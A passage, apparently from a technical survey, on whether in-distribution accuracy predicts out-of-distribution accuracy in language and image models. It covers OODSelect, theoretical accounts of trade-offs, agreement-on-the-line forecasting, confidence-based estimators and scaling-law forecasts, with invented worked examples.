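The similarity term compares how strongly each layer's output responds to small changes in each input feature. Using this term produced 24,000 more models, which made the decline in OOD accuracy obvious. In some cases, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

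The decline is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the falling lines disappeared. What remained was a nearly vertical stripe, as in an earlier large study of the same dataset. An invented example shows why:

| Network | Early checkpoint (ID, OOD) | Late checkpoint (ID, OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 93, 80 | 96, 74 |
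| B | 93, 70 | 96, 64 |
| C | 93, 90 | 96, 84 |

A researcher who keeps only each model's checkpoint with the best ID score sees three models with ID scores of 96% and OOD scores of 74%, 64% and 84%. The two scores then seem unrelated, although each model lost six OOD points as its ID score rose by three. Teney and colleagues point to Spawrious, an image benchmark whose creators tuned every model for ID accuracy and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. All the models reached 98 to 99% ID accuracy, so the creators could hardly have found a correlation in such a narrow range.

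Teney and colleagues saw declines of varying strength on four of five further datasets, two of which contain text. They fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a very small and now old model, with several standard training methods and ten seeds per method, and scored it after every epoch. One task was to sort scientific abstracts into 172 subject categories, with ID and OOD papers from different periods. On this task, ID and OOD accuracy traded off both between checkpoints of a single run and between training methods. The other task was to detect toxicity in a version of Civil Comments that records which identity groups a comment mentions. The trade-off there was clear when they fine-tuned the whole model but minimal when they trained only a final layer.

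The Civil Comments result is weaker evidence about what happens when the data source changes, because all the comments come from the same collection. Its OOD measure is accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of label and identity group, such as toxic comments that mention Christians. Some of the training methods also rebalance the labels, so differences between methods may partly reflect how readily a model gives each answer, as on AdvCivil.

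Teney and colleagues also found OOD scores falling as ID scores rose in other researchers' results. One example is the NLI results in *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), which compares ways of changing the training data, such as adding or filtering examples. In the same researchers' question-answering results, OOD scores rise with ID scores. Gokhale and colleagues report that filtering the training data lowers OOD accuracy on question answering and image classification, although earlier work had found that it improves OOD accuracy on NLI. Teney and colleagues also count the 100 BERT runs scored on HANS as an example, but the HANS scores in those runs vary widely at nearly the same ID score rather than falling as ID scores rise.

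A falling line shows a trade-off among models of one type that learn from the same data in similar ways, but the task itself may not force that trade-off. On Camelyon17, the best published systems beat all of these models both ID and OOD by building in knowledge about the task.

### Two opposed groups with a rising average

So far, the decline has been visible in the score for a whole OOD set, provided that one plots the right models. It can also be hidden inside the set. Suppose half of the comments in an OOD set mention a religion in a friendly way and the other half mention no religion. In the training data, comments that mention a religion are more often toxic. Better models then gain some of their ID accuracy by treating any mention of a religion as a sign of toxicity. Their scores might look like this:

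| Model | ID accuracy | OOD, no religion | OOD, friendly mention | OOD, all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 60% | 70% | 65.0% |
| Medium | 85% | 74% | 65% | 69.5% |
| Strong | 90% | 88% | 60% | 74.0% |

The overall scores lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.9. On friendly mentions, though, each additional point of ID accuracy goes with one fewer point of OOD accuracy. The strong model is still the best choice for this mix of comments, but if more than about 74% of them were friendly mentions, the overall line would slope downward and the weak model would be best.

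### How OODSelect finds the falling part

In this example, we know which comments belong to which group. For most datasets, nobody has recorded the relevant groups. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, therefore search for them using only the models' answers. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

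1. Train many different models on the ID data and convert their accuracies on held-out ID examples to probits.
2. Build a table with one row per model and one column per OOD example. Enter 1 if the model gets the example right and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Fix the number S of OOD examples to select. Each model's accuracy on a selection is the average of its entries in the selected columns.
4. Look for the selection of S examples for which the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is lowest.
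5. Compute the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible selections to try them all in step 4. OODSelect instead gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly it does so. The method uses 60% of the models for this search, 20% to choose its settings and the last 20% for the final test.

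For text, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 710 models on Civil Comments, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, which are all now old. The OOD comments differed from the training comments in the identity groups they mention. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.98 over all 52,823 OOD comments, but −0.96 over a selection of 25,000 of them.

The other datasets contain images. For each one, the table gives a large selection with a negative (Pearson) correlation, together with its rank correlation.

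| OOD data | Models | Correlation, all examples | Examples selected | Correlation, selection | Rank correlation, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 50,000 (70%) | −0.83 | −0.87 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
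| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-rays show the largest effect. The models learned from four collections of X-rays to detect abnormalities, and the OOD images came from a fifth. On a selection of 70% of these OOD images, the models with better ID scores did worse. The correlation for 55,000 images (77%) is less certain because Salaudeen and colleagues report it as both −0.60 and −0.46. For 60,000 images, it was about zero.

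They conclude that rank correlations, which a few extreme models can't distort, support the same findings. That is true for the comments and the X-rays, but the rank correlation is positive on the Camelyon17 and PACS selections in the table, so the negative Pearson correlation there may come from a few unusual models.

Camelyon17 also shows how much the choice of models matters. Miller and colleagues found a wide scatter, Teney and colleagues found that OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, and Salaudeen and colleagues found correlations of 0.80 and 0.99 for two unfamiliar hospitals. A testbed with many weak models can have a high correlation because weak models do badly both ID and OOD, even if ID accuracy is a poor predictor of OOD accuracy among the good models.

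### Would a search find this anywhere?

OODSelect looks for a negative correlation, so finding one among the models used in the search is unsurprising. With tens of thousands of examples to choose from, it could pick those that the better models happened to get wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues use several controls for this, some more convincing than others.

Random selections of 25,000 comments still had a correlation of 0.98, which shows that the comments found by searching are unusual. This doesn't answer the objection, because the random selections didn't come from a search.

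The test on new models does address it. If models differed only in one level of skill, as in the hardness model, better models would have higher expected accuracy on any selection, however the search chose it. A search could exploit lucky answers from the models it used, but that luck would not carry over to new models. The negative correlations on held-out models are therefore evidence that models differ in more than one kind of skill.

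However, the held-out models are not entirely new. Two versions of RoBERTa trained with different settings probably share many mistakes, and a random split can put one in the search and the other in the test. With about a dozen model families for text, the search could pick comments that the better families misclassify for reasons unrelated to ID accuracy. To check this, Salaudeen and colleagues kept whole families out of the search. They show the result for chest X-rays, where the correlation changed in strength but their conclusion held, and the result for comments needs the same check.

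Difficulty doesn't explain the selections either. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the examples that most models got wrong, and they describe the correlations on these as close to zero. For comments, this is true only of selections of up to 5,000, where the correlation is 0.00, probably because nearly every model got nearly all of these comments wrong, which left no variation to correlate. For the 25,000 hardest comments, the correlation was 0.98, compared with −0.96 for the OODSelect comments. This contrast is better evidence than the zeros because the two selections are the same size and the models' scores vary on both.

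The search also doesn't always succeed. On the PACS sketches, it found only a weak negative correlation with a subset of 6% of the images, and the correlation was zero by the time the subset reached 750 images (19%).

Another control used models that match images with text and had no training on the ID datasets. On the OODSelect images, the correlations between their ID and OOD accuracies ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. This fits the view that training on the ID data causes the reversal. But these models may have seen the public test images before, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading the result as a sign of robustness.

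A large selection can make the problem look worse than it is, because a correlation doesn't show how far accuracy falls. Suppose a weak and a strong model both get 23,000 of 25,000 selected comments right, while on the other 2,000 the weak model gets 1,200 right and the strong one 800. The weak model then scores 96.8% on the selection and the strong one 95.2%. If other models lie between them, the correlation can be close to −1, even though accuracy drops by only 1.6 points and the models differ on at most 2,000 comments. So we can't conclude from the Civil Comments result that better models do worse on half of all comments. The slope on the selection, or the number of comments that better models miss more often, would be more informative.

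It is also unclear what the selected examples have in common. The share of X-rays with no abnormality was almost the same in one selection (39%) as in the full set (38%), so a different mix of labels doesn't explain that result, though one group of lung-lining conditions was somewhat more common (68% against 61%). Checking the labels matters more for the comments, because models that differ in how readily they predict "toxic" would produce a falling line on toxic comments even without a spurious correlation.

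Low similarity to the training data does not reliably identify the examples on which models with better ID scores do worse. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images least similar to the ID images, the correlation between ID and OOD scores often stayed positive. BOSS chooses test sets partly by low similarity, and this criterion may miss such examples.

### When theory predicts a falling line

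A calculation based on a linear model from Teney and colleagues shows how a useful feature can become harmful. Suppose a model must predict a number y from two features, x and z. The reliable feature, x, predicts y with an error variance of 1, both ID and OOD. The fragile feature, z, is y plus independent noise, which has a variance of 0.25 in the ID data.

A model that uses only x has an average squared error of 1 everywhere. The best model for the ID data uses both features:

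prediction = 0.2x + 0.8z

Its average squared error is

0.04 + 0.64 × (variance of the noise in z)

which is 0.20 on the ID data. If the noise variance grows to 4 under the shift, the error becomes 2.6. Adding the fragile feature has then made the model better in distribution and worse out of distribution. But the variance must exceed 1.5, six times its ID value, before the feature does any harm. Below that, the model with both features is better on both sets. Teney and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear regression, with the same condition that the fragile feature must change enough.

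In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe another way a falling line can arise, which requires wrong labels in the training data. They divide features into signal features, which determine the true label, and nuisance features, which are unrelated to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features, so it would not affect a classifier that ignored them.

A model that fits every training example must also fit the mislabelled ones. The signal features point to the true label, so the model has to memorise the wrong labels through nuisance features. More training data improves the model's use of the signal, which raises ID accuracy. But it also adds more wrong labels to memorise, which increases the weight on nuisance features and lowers OOD accuracy.

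Sanyal and colleagues prove how bad this can get for a linear classifier that answers "positive" when its score is above zero. Under the shift, the probability of error on an example that it had classified as positive is at least

1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

where k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, τ and M are the sizes of its smallest and largest weights on them, γ is how far the shift moves these features against the weights on average, σ measures how much the shift varies, and C is the highest score of any example. The bound applies only if the average push from the shift, kτγ, is at least as large as C.

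For example, suppose every nuisance weight has size 0.1, with γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2. With 50 nuisance features, the shift lowers the score by 2.5 on average, and the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 22%. With 100 features, the shift lowers the score by 5, and the bound rises to 99%.

Their simulations are consistent with this account. When the data had one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and some wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. Larger training sets raised both when the labels were clean.

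They also trained more than 400 image networks on satellite photographs in which the region was spuriously correlated with the label. When the networks fitted clean labels perfectly, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. When the researchers corrupted each label with probability 0.5 and the networks fitted all the labels, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. The relationship was positive, though weaker than with clean labels, when networks did not fit all the corrupted labels, for example because training stopped early.

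Sanyal and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations without wrong labels were not enough to reverse the line in their image datasets. In the calculation with x and z, a fragile feature is enough by itself. The two results are compatible because a fragile feature reverses the line only if it changes enough under the shift, and the one in the satellite photographs may not have changed enough.

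These experiments used images and artificial data, so it is uncertain how often the mechanism matters for language models. A language model trained on a large labelled dataset for only a few epochs may never memorise most of the wrong labels. Training for many epochs on a small, carelessly labelled dataset would be closer to the conditions the theory assumes. Researchers could test this by corrupting a known share of the labels in MNLI or Civil Comments, then comparing models trained until they fit every label with models whose training stopped earlier.

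### Why a clean line can be a bad sign in a benchmark

Researchers often use benchmarks to test whether models depend on spurious correlations, and for that purpose a clean rising line may be a defect. In the calculation above, suppose a benchmark's OOD data raise the noise variance in z from 0.25 to 1. The model that uses z then has an error of 0.68, and the one that avoids it has an error of 1. The model that uses z would rank first on both ID and OOD data, even though its error would be 2.6 on data where the variance is 4. A rising line can therefore mean that models don't rely on fragile features, or that they do but the shift is too mild to change the ranking.

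Salaudeen and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical analysis by Salaudeen, Chiou, Weng and Koyejo, *Are domain generalization benchmarks with accuracy on the line misspecified?* (2025), which suggests prioritizing datasets without accuracy-on-the-line. They offer the OODSelect subsets as a way to extract such test sets from existing benchmarks.

Colored MNIST, a toy image benchmark, does penalise a shortcut. Its images are handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. The correlation has the same direction in two of its three groups of images and is reversed in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods keep high accuracy on the first two groups but do badly on the reversed one. Adding a fourth group with the reversed correlation made the gap between the worst and the typical accuracy much smaller, while adding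 one with the usual correlation left a large gap.

A benchmark isn't necessarily good just because ID and OOD scores don't fall along a line, though. Scores can also scatter because the test set is small, the labels are wrong, or all the models perform near chance. And a rising line is a useful finding in studies of how models cope with an ordinary change of source, such as the SQuAD study with New York Times passages.

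Choosing test sets because better ID scores go with worse OOD scores on them also creates the same kind of problem as choosing them for their difficulty, as BOSS does. Such sets can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in an average, but they can't show how common it is. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend developing methods that improve accuracy on both the full OOD set and the selected part. Requiring both also guards against a model that does well on the selected examples only because it gives a different answer more often.

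## Forecasting OOD performance

Yuan and colleagues write that the patterns in BOSS "could potentially facilitate the forecasting of OOD robustness" as ID scores improve, but they make no forecast themselves. Their lines describe models they had already tested, and someone who chooses between a line, a bend and a V after seeing the points will usually find one that fits.

A forecast needs a fitted line, a new model of the same kind as those in the fit, and evidence that the line works for models outside the fit. It is hard to know in advance which models are of the same kind. In the BOSS sentiment plots, a line through T5-small's scores would badly underestimate T5-large's OOD performance. To get evidence that the line works, researchers have to leave some models out of the fit, predict their OOD scores and compare the predictions with the actual scores. If they choose those models at random,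 most will lie between models in the fit, which makes the test too easy. Leaving out the strongest models is a better test of whether the line can predict even stronger ones.

### Extending a line to stronger models

Suppose a team has a labelled OOD test set and a few weak models. Once a stronger model exists, the team can test it on that set, so a forecast is mainly useful before training, for example when deciding whether to pay for a larger model. At that stage the team must also guess the new model's ID score, and any error in that guess carries over to the OOD forecast.

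In this invented example, the team has three models, with ID accuracies of 60, 70 and 80%. The models lie exactly on a probit line with a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of −0.5. The team does not know that the slope rises to 1.4 above 80% ID accuracy.

| ID accuracy | Forecast from the line | Actual OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| 70% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| 80% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
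| 85% | 46.6% | 54.4% |
| 92% | 52.5% | 73.4% |

The forecast for the best model is 21 points too low. If the team had fitted the line to the first two models and checked it on the third, the third would have fallen exactly on the line. Checks on existing models cannot reveal a turning point that lies beyond the best of them.

Noise makes the forecast imprecise even when the line is straight. With 1,000 OOD examples, each OOD score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the team has only the first two models, extending the line to 92% magnifies these errors and gives the forecast a 95% interval of about ±17 points, assuming the two errors are independent. More models, especially strong ones, would narrow the interval.

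The T5-3B scores that Yuan and colleagues published for question answering allow a small test on real data. A line through the model's scores before fine-tuning and after five examples, extended to its SQuAD score after full fine-tuning, gives a forecast that is too low on all three shifts:

| OOD set | Error on plain percentages | Error on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | about 18 points | about 3 points |
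| NewsQA | about 25 points | about 11 points |
| SearchQA | about 14 points | about 9 points |

Two points from one model are a poor basis for a forecast, but the choice of scale clearly matters. Forecasters have to choose the scale before making the forecast, since anyone can find a better one after seeing the result.

A team may also have labels for one OOD set and want a forecast for another. Boglioni and colleagues found inconsistent partial correlations, so a model that beats its forecast on HANS may fall short on PAWS. The forecast should use the actual model's ID score, not an average for its type, because scores varied widely across their repeated runs. Three runs of OLMo2 32B, each trained on 128 MNLI examples, averaged 82% on SNLI with a spread of about 25 points, and their MNLI scores had a spread of 12 points. The OOD accuracy of the older OPT models also varied widely from one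 checkpoint to the next, so a forecast could be right for one checkpoint and wrong for the one after it.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Often a team has plenty of text from the new source but no labels for it, and so can't fit an accuracy line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way round this for image classifiers. They measured how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. On shifts where accuracies follow a straight probit line, they found that the agreement rates of pairs of models follow nearly the same line:

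probit of a model's OOD accuracy = a × probit of its ID accuracy + b

probit of a pair's OOD agreement = a × probit of the pair's ID agreement + b

The slope a and the intercept b are the same in both equations. A team can therefore estimate them from agreement and use them for accuracy. The simplest version of this procedure, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Train at least three models on the ID data and measure their accuracy on held-out ID examples.
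2. For every pair of models, measure how often the two give the same answer on the ID examples and on the unlabelled OOD examples.
3. Convert the agreement rates to probits and fit a straight line by least squares, which gives a and b.
4. Convert each model's ID accuracy to a probit, multiply by a, add b and convert the result back to a percentage.

Here is an invented example with three models, A, B and C:

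| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement | ID probit | OOD probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75% | 55.6% | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| A and C | 80% | 60.8% | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| B and C | 85% | 66.6% | 1.04 | 0.43 |

The fitted line has a slope of about 0.8 and an intercept of about −0.4. Model C has an ID accuracy of 88%, which is a probit of 1.175. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 0.4 gives a predicted OOD probit of 0.54, or an accuracy of 70.5%. The same steps give 58.6% for model A (78% ID accuracy) and 63.0% for model B (82%).

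ALine-S gives two models with the same ID accuracy the same forecast. It would therefore be almost useless for telling apart the 100 BERT runs that had nearly equal MNLI scores but very different scores on parts of HANS. A second version, ALine-D, also uses each pair's own OOD agreement:

average OOD probit of the two accuracies = OOD agreement probit + a × (average ID probit of the two accuracies − ID agreement probit)

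For A and B, the average ID probit is 0.84, which is 0.17 above their ID agreement probit. Multiplying 0.17 by 0.8 and adding 0.14 gives an average OOD probit of about 0.275. Each pair of models gives one such equation, in which the unknowns are their OOD accuracies. Two models give one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution, so the method needs at least three models, which give three equations with three unknowns. With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns, and the method finds the accuracies that fit them best.

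For question answering, the agreement between two models is the F1 score of one model's answers when the other's are used as the reference. Baek and colleagues tested this with 99 SQuAD models and the Amazon passages from the 2020 study. The agreement line had an R² of 0.94, and ALine-D's forecasts were off by 2.8 points on average.

Agreement doesn't have to follow accuracy, because two models can agree on a wrong answer. If they did so much more often under the shift, agreement would stay high while accuracy fell. The method therefore depends on how much models' mistakes overlap. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, a 2025 conference paper, proves guarantees for linear classifiers that start from random weights, in a setting much like the Gaussian model of accuracy-on-the-line. These guarantees don't cover large pre-trained models, so whether agreement follows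 accuracy in those models has to be tested by experiment.

### Fine-tuned models that agree too much

Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model start out nearly identical, and light fine-tuning may not make them different enough. Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested this with 450 fine-tuning runs of two small and now old models, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M. They trained on SQuAD or MNLI for different lengths of time to vary the ID scores, and introduced one source of randomness at a time: the order of the training examples, which 10% of the training data was used, or the random starting weights of the output layer (or "head"), which turns the model's internal state into an answer.

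The table gives the average error of the ALine-D forecasts as a percentage of the actual score:

| What differs between runs | SQuAD to Reddit | SQuAD to Amazon | MNLI to SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 3.48% | 6.34% | 11.70% |
| Order of the training data | 9.59% | 10.30% | 15.40% |
| Sample of the training data | 13.94% | 16.21% | 15.50% |

The errors are relative, so if the actual F1 is 70, an error of 3.48% is about 2.4 points and an error of 13.94% is almost 10 points. Only random heads consistently gave good agreement lines, though the difference was much smaller on SNLI, where even the best forecasts were off by more than 10%. The third row is harder to interpret because its models were also trained on much less data.

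With the other two sources of randomness, the models agreed with each other too often on OOD examples. Their agreement line was straight but too close to the diagonal, so it underestimated the drop in accuracy. A good fit therefore doesn't rule out this error. If the three OOD agreement rates in the example with A, B and C had been 71.7, 77.1 and 82.5%, the line would have fit just as well, but with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.1. The forecast for model C would have been 85.9% instead of 70.5%.

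The source of randomness seems to matter more when training moves a model less far from its starting point. The differences were larger when Saxena and colleagues trained only a new output layer on top of an image model. When they trained an image network from scratch for up to 200 epochs, any source of randomness was enough.

A team can also use models fine-tuned from different pre-trained models. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned eleven pre-trained models, including several sizes of OPT and GPT-2, Llama-2-7B, and two chat models derived from Llama-2-7B. For a given shift, all of them lay on the same accuracy line, and the agreement line closely matched it. This is consistent with the 2022 question-answering testbed, in which fully fine-tuned models of different types shared a trend. A team can therefore save work by downloading models that others have already fine-tuned for the task.

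The approach did not work for models without fine-tuning. For zero-shot OLMo-7B checkpoints, neither F1 nor agreement showed a clear linear trend. This seriously limits the approach, because most current language models are used through prompts without fine-tuning.

A simpler use of agreement may still help with prompted models. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5-Turbo and Qwen3.5-Plus predicted people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models' agreement rate had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy. A researcher could therefore run the models on unlabelled names from a new population to get an early indication of whether the task is feasible there. This is a rough guide because it is based on one task and only eight settings, and it ranks settings by difficulty without giving the accuracy in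 any of them. When Saxena and colleagues used the raw agreement rate to estimate the score on new question-answering passages, the average error was 23 to 27%.

### Forecasts from a model's confidence

Other methods need only one model and use its confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Suppose a model has an ID accuracy of 80% and an average confidence of 85% on ID examples and 75% on OOD ones. Three common estimators would use these figures as follows:

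- *Average confidence* takes the OOD confidence as the estimate, which gives 75%.
- *Difference of confidences* (DoC) subtracts the fall in confidence from the ID accuracy. The fall is 10 points, so the estimate is 70%.
- *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) first finds the confidence level that 80% of the ID examples exceed, to match the ID accuracy. If 62% of the OOD examples exceed that level, the estimate is 62%.

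These methods are cheap, but they work only if confidence falls in step with accuracy. A model that relies on word overlap can be as confident when the shortcut fails as when it works. Saxena and colleagues compared the three methods with ALine on a varied set of fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models. The errors are again percentages of the actual score:

| OOD set | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DoC | Average confidence |
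|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit passages | 3.6 | 3.5 | 19.1 | 9.2 | 30.9 |
| Amazon passages | 3.6 | 4.9 | 24.4 | 7.3 | 34.9 |
| New York Times passages | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 26.0 |
| New Wikipedia passages | 6.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 26.0 |
| MNLI mismatched | 0.6 | 0.4 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| SNLI | 2.9 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 3.8 |

ALine was more accurate on every set except the new Wikipedia passages, where ATC had a slightly smaller error. ALine's advantage was largest on Reddit and Amazon, the two question-answering shifts with the largest drops. The small errors on MNLI mismatched mean little, because models score almost the same there as on ordinary MNLI, so forecasting no change would also give a small error. Confidence methods have no natural version for F1, so on question answering the researchers used them to estimate the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

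*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) is a newer method that also needs only one model. It works with logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible answer before converting them to probabilities. ALSA places reference points, called anchors, among the logits. It uses labelled ID examples to learn where each anchor should be, how far its influence reaches and whether answers near it tend to be right or wrong. For a new example, it adds up the anchors' influences and converts the total to a probability that the model's answer is correct. If the example is too far from every anchor, ALSA treats the answer as no more likely to be correct than a random guess. The forecast is the average of these probabilities over the OOD examples.

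On two shifts between groups within a collection of Amazon reviews, the best version of ALSA was off by 1.0 and 1.2 points on average. DoC was off by 2.2 and 2.7 points, and ATC by about 5.9 points on both. The comparison did not include ALine, so we can't tell from it whether ALSA or ALine is better. These shifts are mild, since all the text is from Amazon reviews.

ALSA's advantage may come from learning that a given level of confidence is more reliable for some answers than for others, which a single threshold can't represent. Its inventors offer a different explanation, that converting logits to probabilities discards useful information about their size. But ALSA measures the distance from an anchor by the angle between two lists of logits, which ignores their overall size. It treats the logits (2, 1) and (4, 2) as identical, although the model's confidence would be 73% in the first case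 and 88% in the second.

In a broader comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free estimators, including ATC, DoC and a method based on agreement, on 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. It measured how closely each method's predicted ranking of models or datasets matched their ranking by actual score. Most methods did well on images with artificial damage such as noise or blur, which earlier studies had mainly used, but generally failed on natural shifts. Only two of the 29 datasets contain text, so the result is mainly about images, but it suggests caution about any estimator that has been shown to work only on artificial or mild shifts.

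*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes using a second, more broadly trained model to guide estimates of performance under a shift. It argues that estimates based only on the model under test become unreliable because the shift biases that model's predictions. Adding a second model could reveal the tested model's confident mistakes, but only those the second model doesn't share.

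### When agreement warns of failure, and when it can't

On images, Baek and colleagues found that where in-distribution and OOD accuracies don't follow a line, agreement rates don't either. A team without any OOD labels could therefore see from the scatter in agreement rates that it shouldn't trust the forecast. On the tumour images of Camelyon17, for example, the agreement line in the later study by Saxena and colleagues had an R² of only 0.59.

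The agreement line has to fit very closely, though. Saxena and colleagues counted ALine as reliable only where the line had an R² above 0.95, and left other shifts out of their main comparison. Even with an R² of 0.93 on one kind of blurred image, the ALine-D forecasts were off by 66% on average, compared with 25% for ATC. ATC was usually better on the excluded shifts, so a team might reasonably switch to it when the agreement line fits less closely.

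A forecasting method that doesn't use OOD labels can't detect a change in what the labels mean. Suppose two teams label the same tweets, and one marks every rude tweet as toxic while the other marks only hateful ones. The models' answers, agreement and confidence are identical on both datasets, so the forecasts are too, but the models' accuracies may be very different.

A change in the mix of labels can cause an equally large error. On AdvCivil, about 81% of comments appear to be toxic, compared with about 11% in Civil Comments. Imagine a model that ignores the text and answers "toxic" at random 10% of the time, and another that does so 30% of the time:

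| | Civil Comments (ID) | AdvCivil (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first model | 81% | 25% |
| Accuracy of the second model | 66% | 38% |
| Agreement between them | 66% | 66% |

The two models agree equally often on both datasets because their answers don't depend on the comments. The same is true of any other pair of such models, so all the pairs lie exactly on the diagonal. The agreement line fits perfectly and predicts no drop in accuracy, but the first model's accuracy falls by 56 points, and the accuracy line slopes downward. The error would be smaller for real classifiers, whose answers do depend on the comments. The example is still a reason to compare how often models give each answer on the two datasets before trusting the forecast.

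A dataset can also have a good agreement line overall but contain a hidden subset on which better models do worse. To guard against this, a team could check agreement separately for groups it knows about, such as comments that mention a religion, but not for groups that nobody has identified.

Even a small labelled sample would help with several of these problems. With 100 labelled OOD examples, the 95% interval around an accuracy estimate is at most about 10 points either way. That is too wide to choose between similar models, but it would show that a forecast of 81% is wrong when the true accuracy is 25%.

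### From pre-training loss to benchmark scores

Developers of large models want to predict a model's benchmark results before training it. They can already forecast fairly well how the loss on general text will fall as they use more computation. They then need a second curve that converts this loss into performance on a particular task.

Pre-training data had the largest effect on the curves that Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted to their 6,000 checkpoints. A forecast can therefore carry over between architectures trained on the same data, even from Llama to Mamba, which processes text in a very different way. But the developer has to know the training data quite exactly, because models trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text, lay on a slightly different curve from models trained on the same collection without its duplicates. The curves fitted worst for models with a high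 loss, mostly from early in training. Developers would most like to extrapolate from these models because they take the least compute to train.

These curves predict the loss on the correct answer, which can fall without accuracy improving. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and 12% to a wrong one. After more training, it assigns them 20% and 25%. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 2.30 to 1.61, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. Something like this happened on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The Mamba models never did better than chance on it, yet their loss followed the curve as closely as on other benchmarks.

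Forecasts of the task scores themselves are much less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models at different scales. That study had proposed a relationship of the form

task score = a × exp(c × x) + b

where x measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, and a, b and c come from the fit. The score is then a straight-line function of exp(c × x), which makes it easy to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues found a close fit on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, the scores got worse as models improved, went up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low and then jumped.

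The jumps pose the same problem as the turning point in the invented example. A curve fitted to models before the jump contains no information about what happens after it. A different curve might fit some of the jumps, so some of the 28 tasks may be predictable in principle. But someone with only small models would have to know which curve to use.

The trend can also depend on which held-out text researchers use to measure the loss, a choice that seems unimportant. To compare models trained on different text, they need to measure loss on the same held-out text. With one such set, models trained on the C4 and RedPajama collections followed the same trend on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With a set of computer code instead, the C4 models appeared to do much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, changing the held-out text reversed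 which collection looked better.

Lourie and colleagues also compared two earlier studies that shared ten tasks. On three of these, the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down as loss fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The first study used fewer answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, probably because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

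Mayilvahanan and colleagues found good fits for losses, while Lourie and colleagues found poor fits for task scores. These results are compatible because a loss can improve smoothly when the score, which depends on which answer ranks first, may not. The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and models, so it shouldn't be taken as the chance that a new forecast will succeed.

Both studies tested models that had not been fine-tuned on the task, which may explain why their results appear to conflict with those of Saxena and colleagues. Saxena's models had different pre-training data but lay on one accuracy line after fine-tuning on SQuAD or MNLI. Fine-tuning on the same examples may remove some of the differences created by pre-training, or the pre-training datasets may have been too similar for a difference to show. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the loss study's Llama and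 Mamba models on SQuAD and checking whether their separate curves merge.

ID loss is at least a better guide to OOD performance than some more elaborate measures. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a language model's internal geometry predicts its loss on OOD data, which was computer code. One measure, roughly the number of independent directions that the model's final internal states occupy, had a rank correlation of 0.83 with OOD loss. After the researchers controlled for ID loss, the correlation fell to 0.12. The measure had looked useful mainly because it tracked how good the model was overall. Any proposed predictor of OOD performance should be shown to work after controlling for ID loss.

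### Rankings after fine-tuning on each benchmark

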